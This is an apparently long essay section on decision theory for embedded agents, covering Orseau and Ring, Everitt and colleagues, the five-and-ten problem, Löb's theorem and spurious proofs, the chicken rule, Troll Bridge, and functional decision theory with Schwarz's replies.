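They start by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment. In each cycle, the agent proposes a program to run next, and the environment determines which one actually runs. Although an outside machine still does the agent's computing, no agent can now do at least as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that detects that agent's code and gives it no reward, but gives every other agent the full reward.

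Next they remove the outside machine, so that the environment computes the agent. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t. The value of a history is then

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here ρ gives the probability of each way the world might continue, u measures how good a history is, and γₜ sets the weight given to time t. The best agent is the starting program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest value.

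Orseau and Ring's formula maximises only once, over starting programs, whereas AIXI's has a max for every remaining cycle. ρ predicts everything the agent does afterwards. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a pattern in a small square and scores 1 for every step that one part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. Gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) can destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting pattern whose heart lasts longest on average. It may have to learn about gliders and dodge them, but after a few steps there may be no boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid.

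They write that in this model only the processes that define the starting program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring's equation measures an agent by what a superintelligent designer, thinking about reality from outside, would choose to put into the world. Soares objects that someone has to supply ρ, which already contains our beliefs about the universe. The problem was how an agent inside the universe could learn about it. Both objections seem right. The designer has a function from starting programs to scores, so she is in Alexei's position. Spohn moved the boundary from the act to the decision behind it, and Orseau and Ring move it further back, to whoever wrote the code. Their equation explains what it means for an embedded agent to do well, but not how the agent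 should think.

### A hidden state behind the act

Everitt and colleagues, who include Hutter, keep the agent's own decision in the model. They use three variables: a hidden state s, an action a and a percept e. In their causal graph, arrows run from s to a, from s to e and from a to e, so that

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

The arrow from s to a is what makes the model non-dualistic in their sense, because it lets the world hold information about the agent. Petting a kitten, for example, may be pleasant and may also be evidence that the agent has a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. They then compare three formulas for the expected utility of an act:

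- Savage: Σ(e) Pₐ(e) × u(e)
- Evidential: Σ(e) P(e | a) × u(e), with P(e | a) = Σ(s) P(s | a) × P(e | s, a)
- Causal: Σ(e) P(e | do(a)) × u(e), with P(e | do(a)) = Σ(s) P(s) × P(e | s, a)

The evidential and causal formulas differ only in whether the probability of the hidden state is conditional on the act.

The formula that Everitt and colleagues call Savage's requires Pₐ, the probability of each percept for each act. The rules of a video game specify Pₐ, but Newcomb's problem leaves it open. If the box is full half the time overall, Jeffrey would set the probability of a full box at 0.99 for taking one box and 0.01 for taking both, while Skyrms would set it at 0.5 for both acts. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Savage's formulation needs a specification that "tells us whether to act evidentially, causally, or otherwise".

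They are right that something is missing, but the formula isn't quite Savage's. In his theory, Pₐ(e) is the total probability of the states in which the act leads to e, so it follows from the states and the acts. A model in which each act has its own outcome probabilities is closer to Fishburn's, which Spohn preferred. Savage's theory leaves open the choice of states, as the dispute over w showed.

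Everitt and colleagues count both evidential and causal decision theory as non-dualistic. If they are right, philosophers had two theories for agents inside the world decades before anyone spoke of embedded agency, and the charge applies much less widely than Demski and Garrabrant suggest. But they add that neither kind of agent is "fully physicalistic", because neither agent's model of the environment includes the agent itself. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with the same source code, who defects if and only if the agent does. The link between the two choices is logical, not causal, so they say that their causal graphs leave it out. This seems a bigger problem for causal theory than for evidential theory, because an evidential agent could treat the shared code as the hidden state, and her act would then be evidence about what her opponent will do.

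### Choosing more than once

When the agent acts many times, the hidden state can influence every action and every percept. The agent's model of the environment includes probabilities for its own future actions, and the model must assign every action a nonzero probability in every hidden state. Otherwise the agent could be certain that it won't take some action, and then it couldn't condition on taking it, which is how the five-and-ten problem begins.

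Everitt and colleagues find two ways to extend evidential theory to this setting. The agent can predict its next percept from the action it is about to take, which they describe as considering "what I do next". Alternatively, it can use both that action and its whole plan for later as evidence, which they describe as considering "the kind of agent I am".

The two kinds of evidential agent act differently in the parasite case. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Neither kind of agent would pet the kitten, since that would be evidence of infection. The agent who conditions on her whole plan concludes at the start, from her plan not to pet a kitten, that she is probably healthy and doesn't need the doctor. The agent who conditions only on her next action doesn't have that evidence yet, so she pays for the doctor.

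Causal decision theory has only one extension. Setting a future action by intervention cuts its link to the hidden state, so the agent learns nothing about that state from her plan.

Everitt and colleagues programmed all three rules and ran them on five problems. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that will cost her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. In another, she can look into the opaque box before she chooses.

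| | Evidential, next action | Evidential, whole plan | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
| With a contract | doesn't sign, one box | doesn't sign, one box | signs, one box |
| With a look inside | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | doesn't mind looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | doesn't pet | doesn't pet | pets |
| Kitten and doctor | sees doctor, doesn't pet | no doctor, doesn't pet | sees doctor, pets |

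The causal agent signs only if the predictor hasn't yet made his forecast. The contract makes taking one box her better option, the predictor foresees this, and she ends up with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. The evidential agents refuse to look because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside. Everitt and colleagues judge a rule by how much utility it produces, a standard a two-boxer would reject, and so conclude that causal theory fails on the Newcomb problems and evidential theory fails on the kitten problems.

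They also show that a causal agent's choices depend on how the modeller divides up the uncertainty. Two models can assign the same probability to every action and percept but differ in how much of the uncertainty belongs to the hidden state. A causal agent may act differently in the two models, while an evidential agent acts the same way in both. For example, a modeller could drop the hidden state from Newcomb's problem and treat the contents of the box as a chance event that follows the act and matches it 99% of the time. A causal agent would then take one box too. Most people would call that a bad model, because the contents are settled before the choice. But nobody can tell this from the agent's probabilities for actions and percepts without already knowing the causal order, which supports Pearl's remark that the direction of causation depends on what the modeller leaves out.

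### Blackmail and copies

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that takes a description of a world and an agent in it and identifies the agent's best action. If the agent and the world are both deterministic, the agent will take exactly one action. They argue that neither evidential nor causal decision theory gives a satisfactory account of what would have happened if it had taken another.

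Their main case against evidential theory is a blackmail story. An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the system perfectly and knows whether there is a scandal sends it a message asking for $100 million. She sends the message only if there is no scandal and she predicts the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts it won't. An evidential agent that receives the message pays, because it reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, so it would lose $100 million instead of $150 million.

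An agent that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse has an expected loss of only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Soares and Fallenstein present this as a case where Eells's appeal to self-knowledge doesn't help the evidential theorist.

In another example, an agent is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. If the agent assumes it takes the better action, it must also assume that it is damaged and would pay a lot for a reset, so the better action looks bad.

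Soares and Fallenstein argue that causal decision theory treats the action as a single node in a graph, when a real action comes out of many transistors or neurons. It is even harder to identify what counts as "the agent's action" if the agent runs on several machines. They also object that the theory ignores logical links. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, both defect under the theory, though each would get more if both cooperated. They admit that many decision theorists think defecting is rational here.

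The objections to causal theory do concern the boundary. The theory treats the action as a node that it can set freely, which is the objection in version 3, and it holds the copy's choice fixed, which is an instance of version 2. In the blackmail case, by contrast, the evidential agent treats her act as one more event in the world, with all its correlations, and loses money because she takes too many of them into account. This may be a good reason to reject her decision rule, but it doesn't show that the rule places her outside the world.

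### The missing function

Demski and Garrabrant built a general argument from these complaints in *Embedded Agency*, which first appeared online in 2018:

1. Decision theory and AI typically choose an action by arg max, which finds the input that gives a function its highest value.
2. This requires a function from actions to outcomes or scores.
3. An embedded agent has an environment that contains her, and which action she takes is one fact about that environment.
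4. So she has no such function, and a theory has to explain where she would get one.

They admit that the function seems easy to find for someone who describes a decision problem from outside, since she can put different agents into the problem and see which does better. But to do this she must already have divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole in it, and they call that division "most of the work".

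An evidential decision theorist could accept the first three steps and answer the fourth by pointing to the desirabilities she computes from her credences. This is a good answer if those credences are defined and sensible. The dispute is then about whether an agent who knows herself well can have such credences, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss next.

They list four features that set embedded agents apart, and they warn that the features are entangled. Each one bears on a different part of the charge:

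| Feature of an embedded agent | Version of the charge it supports |
|---|---|
| She has no well-defined input and output channels | Version 2: copies and predictors respond to more than her outputs, so the rest of the world may not stay fixed while she compares acts |
| She is smaller than her environment | Version 4: she can't store even one complete hypothesis |
| She can reason about herself and improve herself | Version 1: she needs credences about her own acts. Also version 4: her reasoning is part of what she reasons about |
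| She is made of parts similar to the environment | Version 3: her choice has the same kinds of causes as everything else. Also version 4: thinking uses up time and produces heat |

A card game shows what can happen without clean channels. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob, who understands how she reasons. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it looks like the best move because it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar every time she draws one, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses only 25 cents.

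Alice can find the better policy by choosing a whole plan before she sees her card, as in Savage's "look before you leap" principle. Demski and Garrabrant like this approach, but they doubt, as Savage did, that it can cover a whole life, because it works only if Alice can foresee every situation.

Their argument about size is the hardest to answer with the older theories. AIXI's predictions have a guarantee that holds even if the world isn't computable. If some program has a weight of 2^−20, AIXI's total prediction error, measured in bits, can't exceed that program's by more than 20, however long they both run. No similar guarantee is known for its actions. The proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, and an agent smaller than her world can't normally rely on that. Jeffrey's theory doesn't help with this.

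Self-improvement fits the four versions less well. Much of *Embedded Agency* is about how an agent can trust a more capable successor and how to keep an agent's parts from working against each other. An agent could have credences about her own acts and a good rule for choosing, and still build a successor with the wrong goals.

*Embedded Agency* doesn't mention Savage or Jeffrey in its text or references. It refers to "traditional models of rational action", uses AIXI as its worked example, and cites Nozick and Gibbard and Harper only for problems such as Newcomb's. Its case that dualism runs through current theories therefore rests on AIXI and arg max, without Jeffrey's 1974 complaint about dualism in Savage. But it does discuss Jeffrey's method of evaluating an act by conditioning on it. Demski and Garrabrant object that this method fails when the agent knows what she is going to do, not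 that it puts her outside the world.

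## The five-and-ten problem: what happens when an agent knows its own choice

A robot that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table. It should obviously take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant use this choice, which they call the five-and-ten problem, to show what can go wrong when an agent reasons about itself as part of the world. The difficulty arises if the robot knows which bill it will take.

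An ideal Bayesian robot that knows its code and its situation would know which bill it will take before comparing them. Standard Bayesian theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and what a deterministic program does in a given situation follows logically from its code.

Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. Evidential decision theory values the $10 bill by conditioning on taking it, which means dividing by the credence that it will:

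P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0 / 0

This is undefined. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence in her own act cancelled out because it was above zero, but here the credence is zero and can't be cancelled. In the case of the two robots with the same program, leaving out a proposition with probability zero did no harm, since Emmy couldn't have made it true. Here, leaving out such a proposition would exclude the better of the robot's two options.

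People rarely have this problem. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may have strange ideas about what taking the $5 would mean, for example that she must have gone blind. But those ideas are about the bill she doesn't take, so she still gets her $10. An agent that is sure it will take the $5, and has equally strange ideas about taking the $10, gets only $5 because its strange ideas are about the better option.

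### A proof that makes itself true

Division by zero is at least easy to notice. Demski and Garrabrant's other example is an agent that chooses by searching for proofs, and it takes the $5 without making any error in logic. The universe U and the agent A are two short programs, and each can refer to the other's code:

```
U:  if A = 10, return 10
    if A = 5, return 5

A:  spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
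      "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
      where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

If the agent searches for proofs for long enough, it takes the $5, even though it receives whichever amount it picks. One would expect it to find a proof with x = 5 and y = 10, never find one with x greater than y, and take the $10.

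The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem implies that a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove. A consistent system can't prove "0 = 1", so it also can't prove that "0 = 1" would be true if it were provable. It follows that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

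The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P". Given a proof of L, the system could verify that L is provable and then use L to derive P. So if L is provable, P is provable. Now suppose the system can also prove that if P is provable, P is true. Then it can prove that if L is provable, P is true. This statement is L, so the system has proved L. It can verify that it has done so, and P follows.

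In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument runs:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent will find a proof of it, given enough time.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0. Since x is greater than y, the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true as well.
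5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this, because it has the code of both programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Everything the agent has proved is true, including the claim that it gets nothing if it takes the $10. That claim is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. More thinking won't correct the choice, since the agent needs a long search to find the proof.

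Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for systems with limited memory and speed, and uses it to show that programs able to write proofs about each other can both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. As in the five-and-ten problem, a proof about what the programs will do is part of the reason they do it.

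### Which agents are at risk

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that someone has simply programmed a version of this agent to look for one arbitrary statement and act on it, which has little to do with maximising utility. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated". Their agent takes the $5 if it finds a certain proof and the $10 by default. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, Demski agrees that if the program checked for the opposite proof first, the same reasoning would lead it to take the $10.

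A fairer agent would look for any proofs about what each bill is worth and take the bill proved to be worth more. In this simple universe, it would take the $10 if it tried short proofs first. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2012) shows how that can fail. Suppose the universe runs a long calculation before paying out the $10. An ordinary proof that the $10 bill pays more has to follow the whole calculation. The spurious proof may be shorter, because it relies on the agent never taking that bill and so can skip the calculation. The agent could then take the $5, even though its programmer made the reasonable decision to have it try shorter proofs first.

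Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, finds that for this to happen, a spurious proof must exist and the agent must be able to prove that it would find that proof before any competing one. To prove this, the agent needs to know the order in which it searches.

He works out what such an agent does if it can always tell whether a statement is provable. For each act, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove it would get. If it tries $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill, it takes the $5. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get $0". Since $0 is the first payoff it tries, it would then value the $10 bill at $0 and leave it. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it won't take the $10. If it tries $10 first for the $10 bill instead, this argument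 fails and it takes the $10.

An agent that doesn't compare its options avoids the five-and-ten problem. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) considers a satisficer, which takes an act once it has proved that the act is good enough. If good enough means at least $7, the agent could take the $5 only after proving that doing so yields at least $7. Taking the $5 would make the proved statement false, which can't happen if the agent's proof system proves only truths.

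The problem also affects agents that are not ideal maximisers. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an act is the best one possible, so an agent that abandons a fallback option only if it can prove that something else is better is a much more realistic design. Fallenstein considers such an agent and finds that it is vulnerable too. If the fallback is to take the $10, a spurious proof can convince the agent that doing so is worth only $1, which is less than the $5.

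### Keeping the credence above zero

An evidential decision theorist can avoid dividing by zero by never letting the robot be certain what it will do, as Everitt and colleagues required in their model. This seems realistic, since no robot can be sure that its hardware will run its code correctly. But giving a positive probability to taking the $10 bill only ensures that the robot can calculate an expected value for doing so, and that value may be wrong.

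Here is an invented example. A robot almost always takes the $5. It thinks there is a small chance that it is faulty, in which case it will grab the $10 and lose the money:

| | The robot is working | The robot is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the $5 | credence 0.9990, gets $5 | credence 0 |
| It takes the $10 | credence 0.0001, gets $10 | credence 0.0009, gets nothing |

The robot has a credence of 0.001 that it will take the $10, and in 90% of those cases it is faulty. The expected value of taking the $10 is therefore (0.0001 × 10 + 0.0009 × 0) / 0.001 = $1, so the robot takes the $5, as it expected to.

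The calculation is circular. Taking the $10 is a sign of a fault only because working robots don't do it, and they don't do it because it is a sign of a fault. If the robot had instead thought that, when working, it was equally likely to take either bill, it would have valued taking the $10 at about $9.98 and taken it. Its choice would have confirmed either expectation, and conditioning gives the robot no way to move from the worse one to the better one.

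Eells would answer that the robot needs more self-knowledge. If it tested itself and found that it was working, the $10 bill would be worth $10 again. That would be enough in this example because a working robot still has some small chance of taking the $10. But if only a fault could make it take that bill, passing the test would return its credence that it will do so to zero.

The robot could also learn by experimenting. Demski and Garrabrant discuss epsilon-exploration, in which an agent takes each act with some small probability, even if it thinks the act is a bad one. If the robot plays often enough, it will eventually take the $10 while in working order and discover that the bill is worth $10. It must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the other rounds.

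Exploration causes problems of its own. In the LessWrong discussion, Garrabrant points out that an agent that tries everything will eventually try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. Doing something at random can also have different consequences from doing it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would dismiss it as a one-off. If the applicant concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile and adopted it as a policy, the interviewer would see that in the code and hire someone else.

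One participant in the discussion suggested that the agent explore with an infinitesimal probability, one greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. The agent would never explore in practice, but it would no longer have to divide by zero. Garrabrant replied that conditioning on such an event is "basically like coming in and changing what the agent does". The agent's private source of randomness has no connection to the rest of the world, so an act that comes from it isn't evidence about the rest of the world. Conditioning on such an act is Pearl's intervention in another form, and it brings back version 3 of the charge.

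### Conditioning without dividing

Another remedy is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a square board. The probability that it lands exactly on the vertical line down the middle is zero, but given that it does, the probability that it is in the upper half is plainly 1/2. In the 1950s Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi worked out theories that take conditional probability as basic, so it can be defined even when the condition has probability zero. On such a theory, a robot that is certain to take the $5 can still be sure that it would have $10 given that it took the $10.

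This avoids dividing zero by zero, but the robot could just as consistently be sure that it would get nothing. The robot's other credences determine a conditional probability when it can be calculated as a ratio, but they put almost no constraint on it when the condition has probability zero, so the robot needs some other source for the right number.

The difficulty is worse if the robot knows its own code and every logical truth. The dart could land on the line, but "this program, in this situation, returns 10" is then a contradiction. In Popper's theory, everything has probability 1 given a contradiction, so the robot would be certain that it gets $10 given that it takes the $10, and equally certain that it gets nothing. The spurious proof similarly relied on the fact that a false statement implies anything.

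### Weighing dependency hypotheses

Causal decision theory does better here. In Lewis's version, the value of an act A is

U(A) = Σ(K) P(K) × V(A and K)

where each K is a dependency hypothesis about how outcomes depend on acts. The weights are the agent's credences in the hypotheses, so her credence in the act never appears as a divisor. The robot that might be faulty has a credence of 0.9991 that it is working and would get $10 by taking the $10. That makes the $10 bill worth $9.99, while the $5 bill can't be worth more than $5.

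The formula can still run into a zero probability in a less obvious place, the definition of V. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* sets out Lewis's definition, in which V is itself an average weighted by conditional probabilities. If the robot is certain that it won't take the $10, then "it takes the $10 and K is true" has probability zero for every K, and V may be undefined. Gibbard and Harper's version avoids this as long as each outcome settles everything the robot cares about, because each hypothesis then specifies exactly what the robot would get, so no averaging is needed.

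The robot also needs credences about what would happen if it did something that its code rules out. Demski and Garrabrant call such suppositions counterlogicals, because they suppose something logically impossible, and think that most existing accounts of counterfactuals can't handle them. A causal decision theorist can reply that she only has to imagine the robot's arm moving to the other bill, as though pushed, without imagining that the code returns a different answer.

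That is a good reply for the five-and-ten problem, because nothing else in the room depends on the code. If a second robot ran the same program, she would also have to say whether that robot's arm moves. Her reply also relies on the separation that critics object to. Demski says in the LessWrong discussion that the problem is already solved for an agent that can form a Cartesian boundary and think only about its environment. He wants a theory that works without such a boundary.

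### Playing chicken with the universe

The best-known remedy for proof-searching agents keeps them from knowing their own choices. Slepnev published it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) and credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. The agent follows three steps:

1. If the proof system proves that the agent won't take some act, take that act at once.
2. Otherwise, for every act, find a payoff that the system proves would follow from it. If some act has none, give up.
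3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule. In the five-and-ten problem, the system can prove "if A = 10 then U = 10" from the universe's code alone. If it could also prove "if A = 10 then U = 0", it could prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. But then the chicken rule would make the agent take it, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it can't contain the spurious proof, and the agent takes the $10.

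Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. The predictor's forecast and the agent's choice are two calls to the same program, so the system can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. The agent takes one box. It is a deterministic part of a deterministic universe, and nothing in its code treats it as separate from the rest. This is some of the best evidence that an agent can choose well without a Cartesian boundary. But the agent needs an oracle that can tell whether any given statement is provable, which no computer can do in general.

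Levi's condition is that a chooser mustn't be certain that she won't take a particular option. Slepnev's agent in effect enforces this condition, because if it proves that it won't take an option, it takes that option.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't find the chicken rule wholly satisfactory, since the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It's also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. But he proves that, for the simple agents he studies, nothing else guarantees the best choice. Their equivalent of the rule is to start with the highest possible payoff when searching for what each act would yield. If such an agent ever proved that it wouldn't take an act, that act would appear to have the highest possible payoff.

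Software agents may acquire a similar habit by accident. The forum post *prediction feedback is not the same as undecidability* describes an agent that asks a supervisor for a prediction about its current run and then changes strategy because of the answer, so the prediction affects the behavior it was meant to predict. If agents reliably act against such predictions, nobody can give them an accurate one.

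A more serious objection is that the chicken rule allows a different kind of bad proof. *Troll Bridge*, an essay that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent who wants to cross a bridge. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely and 0 for staying put. If it crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the version with probabilities, the dumb reason is the chicken rule, which makes the agent cross if it gave crossing a probability of zero. When the rule doesn't apply, the agent chooses the option with the higher expected utility and stays put if there is a tie.

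Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. If it crosses anyway, it must be following the chicken rule, because it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. The troll then blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it never crosses.

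The agent can't rule out that its own logic is inconsistent, which would trigger the chicken rule. The argument against crossing holds whatever probability the agent gives to this, however small, and even if the loss from the explosion is only 0.000001. Exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes random crossings. An agent that learns which mathematical claims to believe might cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and never cross again.

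A reader commented that the agent's reasoning sounds sane in plain English: if I crossed, my logic would have to be broken, so I had better not. The reply was that a chess player shouldn't reject a move because only a lunatic would make it, before working out what it leads to. The move may be good and look mad only because she never makes it. The robot that might be faulty makes the same mistake about the $10. Trolls like this one are rare, and the essay allows that the problem may simply be too hard, but an agent can make this mistake even when there is no troll.

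### What the trouble comes from

A boundary between the agent and the world would solve the five-and-ten problem, so one diagnosis is that the agent lacks one. Unlike someone describing the problem from outside, it can't observe how its payoff depends on its act. This diagnosis is fair, but it is an odd basis for the charge that standard decision theory puts the agent outside the world. The problem arises because the agent treats its choice as one more fact about the world, which it wouldn't do if the theory put every agent outside.

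Another diagnosis, like version 4, is that the problem comes from unlimited logical knowledge. Benson-Tilsen thinks that agents who know every logical truth may have to limit their self-knowledge, and he takes this as a reason to develop a theory of uncertainty about logic. This view has some support. Demski's *Understanding Trust* cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid Löb's theorem.

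But limited agents can have the same problem. Critch's theorem covers systems with bounded resources, and the Troll Bridge argument needs only an agent that accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds the relevant one. Blocking Löb's theorem would prevent one way of reaching the spurious proof, but an agent that learned its choice another way, such as from an engineer who had run its code in advance, could still prove any claim about what would happen if it took the other bill.

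The most convincing diagnosis is that these agents use the wrong kind of "if". The proof-searching agent considers what follows logically from taking the $10, and the evidential robot considers what taking the $10 would be a sign of. Neither method shows what an act would achieve when the agent won't do it, or would do it only if something had gone wrong. The faulty robot leaves the $10 on the table even though the example involves no proofs, certainty or unlimited logical ability. A boundary between the agent and the world helps because it already specifies what each act would achieve, as Alexei's video game does for him.

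Jeffrey's theory can still represent an agent who is part of the world, so version 1 of the charge remains false of it. But the five-and-ten problem weakens the claim that conditioning is all such an agent needs to choose. An agent can rely on conditioning if she hasn't made up her mind and her experience covers all her options, but one who can predict her own choice may get no answer, or a bad answer that is self-confirming.

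Demski proposes an intermediate position in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). He argues that if an agent's estimates of what her acts would achieve differ from her conditional expectations, someone can offer her bets that are sure to lose her money. So the two should agree, as evidential decision theory requires, but she shouldn't calculate one from the other. If her estimates are separate beliefs, then proving that crossing leads to an explosion doesn't force her to stop expecting a good result from crossing. The Troll Bridge argument then fails at the step that concludes the agent could only have crossed because of the chicken rule. She crosses, the bridge holds, and her estimates agree with her conditional expectations. Demski says that he hasn't yet constructed a theory that works this way, and the hard part is to explain why the two would agree in ordinary cases if nothing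 in the agent's logic forces them to.

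## 2018 to 2026: how philosophers have answered

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed another remedy for agents who know their own code. In their functional decision theory, an agent asks what would happen if the theory recommended an act to everyone who follows it, rather than what would happen if she took that act. If it recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem, a good predictor would have foreseen this and filled the box, so she should take one box. If two robots run the same program, supposing that the program gives a different output means supposing that both robots act differently.

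Functional decision theory makes one recommendation for each problem, so supposing that it makes any other means supposing something mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but they leave open how to work out probabilities under such a supposition. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post based on his referee's report on their paper, says that nobody has a good model of how to do it. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars, because anything follows from a contradiction. An agent could refuse to draw such conclusions and stay certain of basic arithmetic, but her credences would then break the laws of probability, because basic arithmetic rules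 out what she is supposing.

Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses the act in question. That is possible, since some possible agents do choose it, whatever theory they follow. This would help the robot that knows its own code and has to choose between $5 and $10. "This program returns 10" is a contradiction for that robot, but it can consistently suppose that it is the kind of robot that takes the $10, because someone could have given it a different program. If the robot is certain which program it has, though, the supposition still has probability zero, and the robot's other credences don't settle what would follow. The case of two robots is harder, because giving one a different program leaves the other unchanged unless the supposition also covers whatever made them alike, such as the engineer who programmed both.

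Yudkowsky and Soares accuse causal decision theorists of imagining something impossible too: an agent whose body takes one box while her decision procedure returns "both boxes". Schwarz replies that when he considers what would happen if she took one box, he imagines that her decision procedure chose one box. On this view, causal decision theory doesn't have to separate an agent's act from her own reasoning, although some statements of version 3 suggest that it does. It still has to separate her decision from earlier facts that are correlated with it, such as the prediction.

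### What an agent can choose

Jeffrey's algebra doesn't mark which propositions are up to the agent, a problem Schwarz takes up in *Objects of Choice*. He grants that, in one sense, determinism stops anyone from doing anything except what she actually does, but he says decision theory uses a different sense of "can". In that sense, a decision is available to an agent if some possible change in her beliefs and desires would lead her to make it, and she can do whatever an available decision would bring about. A robot with predictable moves has other options in this sense, as long as different goals or information would have made it move differently.

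He then looks for conditions that an option should meet:

1. The agent can make it true. Otherwise "I lift off into the sky" might come out as a hiker's best option at a junction, and she would be irrational for staying on the ground.
2. Whatever she can make true, choosing some option would make it true. If she can turn left or right, she needs an option for each.
3. No other option entails it. "Raise a hand" is not a third option beside raising the left hand and raising the right.
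4. She could become certain of it just by deciding.

The fourth condition applies to someone with two berries who knows that one is a blueberry and the other is poisonous, but not which is which. She may be sure that she can eat the blueberry, but "eat the blueberry" isn't one of her options, because deciding to eat it wouldn't make her sure that she will.

These conditions conflict. Jeffrey described an experienced marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. By the second condition, he has thousands of options, one for each slightly different way of holding the rifle. By the fourth, he could, just by deciding, become certain which of them he was taking. But he has no idea what forces his joints are exerting. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one exact combination of forces, he wouldn't be irrational for failing to win it. Saying that he chooses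 an intention instead of an act doesn't help, because "I intend to hit the target" doesn't distinguish among the thousands of options.

Schwarz borrows his solution from robotics. Suppose a robot's software can send its motors a signal, L, that usually moves the robot to the left. The floor may be slippery or a glass wall may be in the way, so the robot can't be sure that it will move left. Schwarz adds a special proposition, L*, to the robot's probability function to stand for the signal. L* has no content. It doesn't mean that the robot moves left or that a current flows through a wire, and it is logically compatible with every description of the world. The robot learns from experience what tends to go with L*. It might assign moving left a probability of 0.8 given L*, and lower this to 0.5 when it learns that the floor is probably slippery. When it chooses L*, it becomes certain only of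 L*. Schwarz thinks we should model human choices in the same way, with the brain states that control behavior in place of motor signals.

These special propositions are much like the buttons on Alexei's controller. The agent's picture of the world doesn't entail or rule out any of them, and she finds out what each one does by choosing it. Schwarz concludes that Jeffrey was "not quite right" to represent choices as ordinary propositions. He adds that his model might explain the intuition that people must treat their choices as interventions, but he leaves open whether it does.

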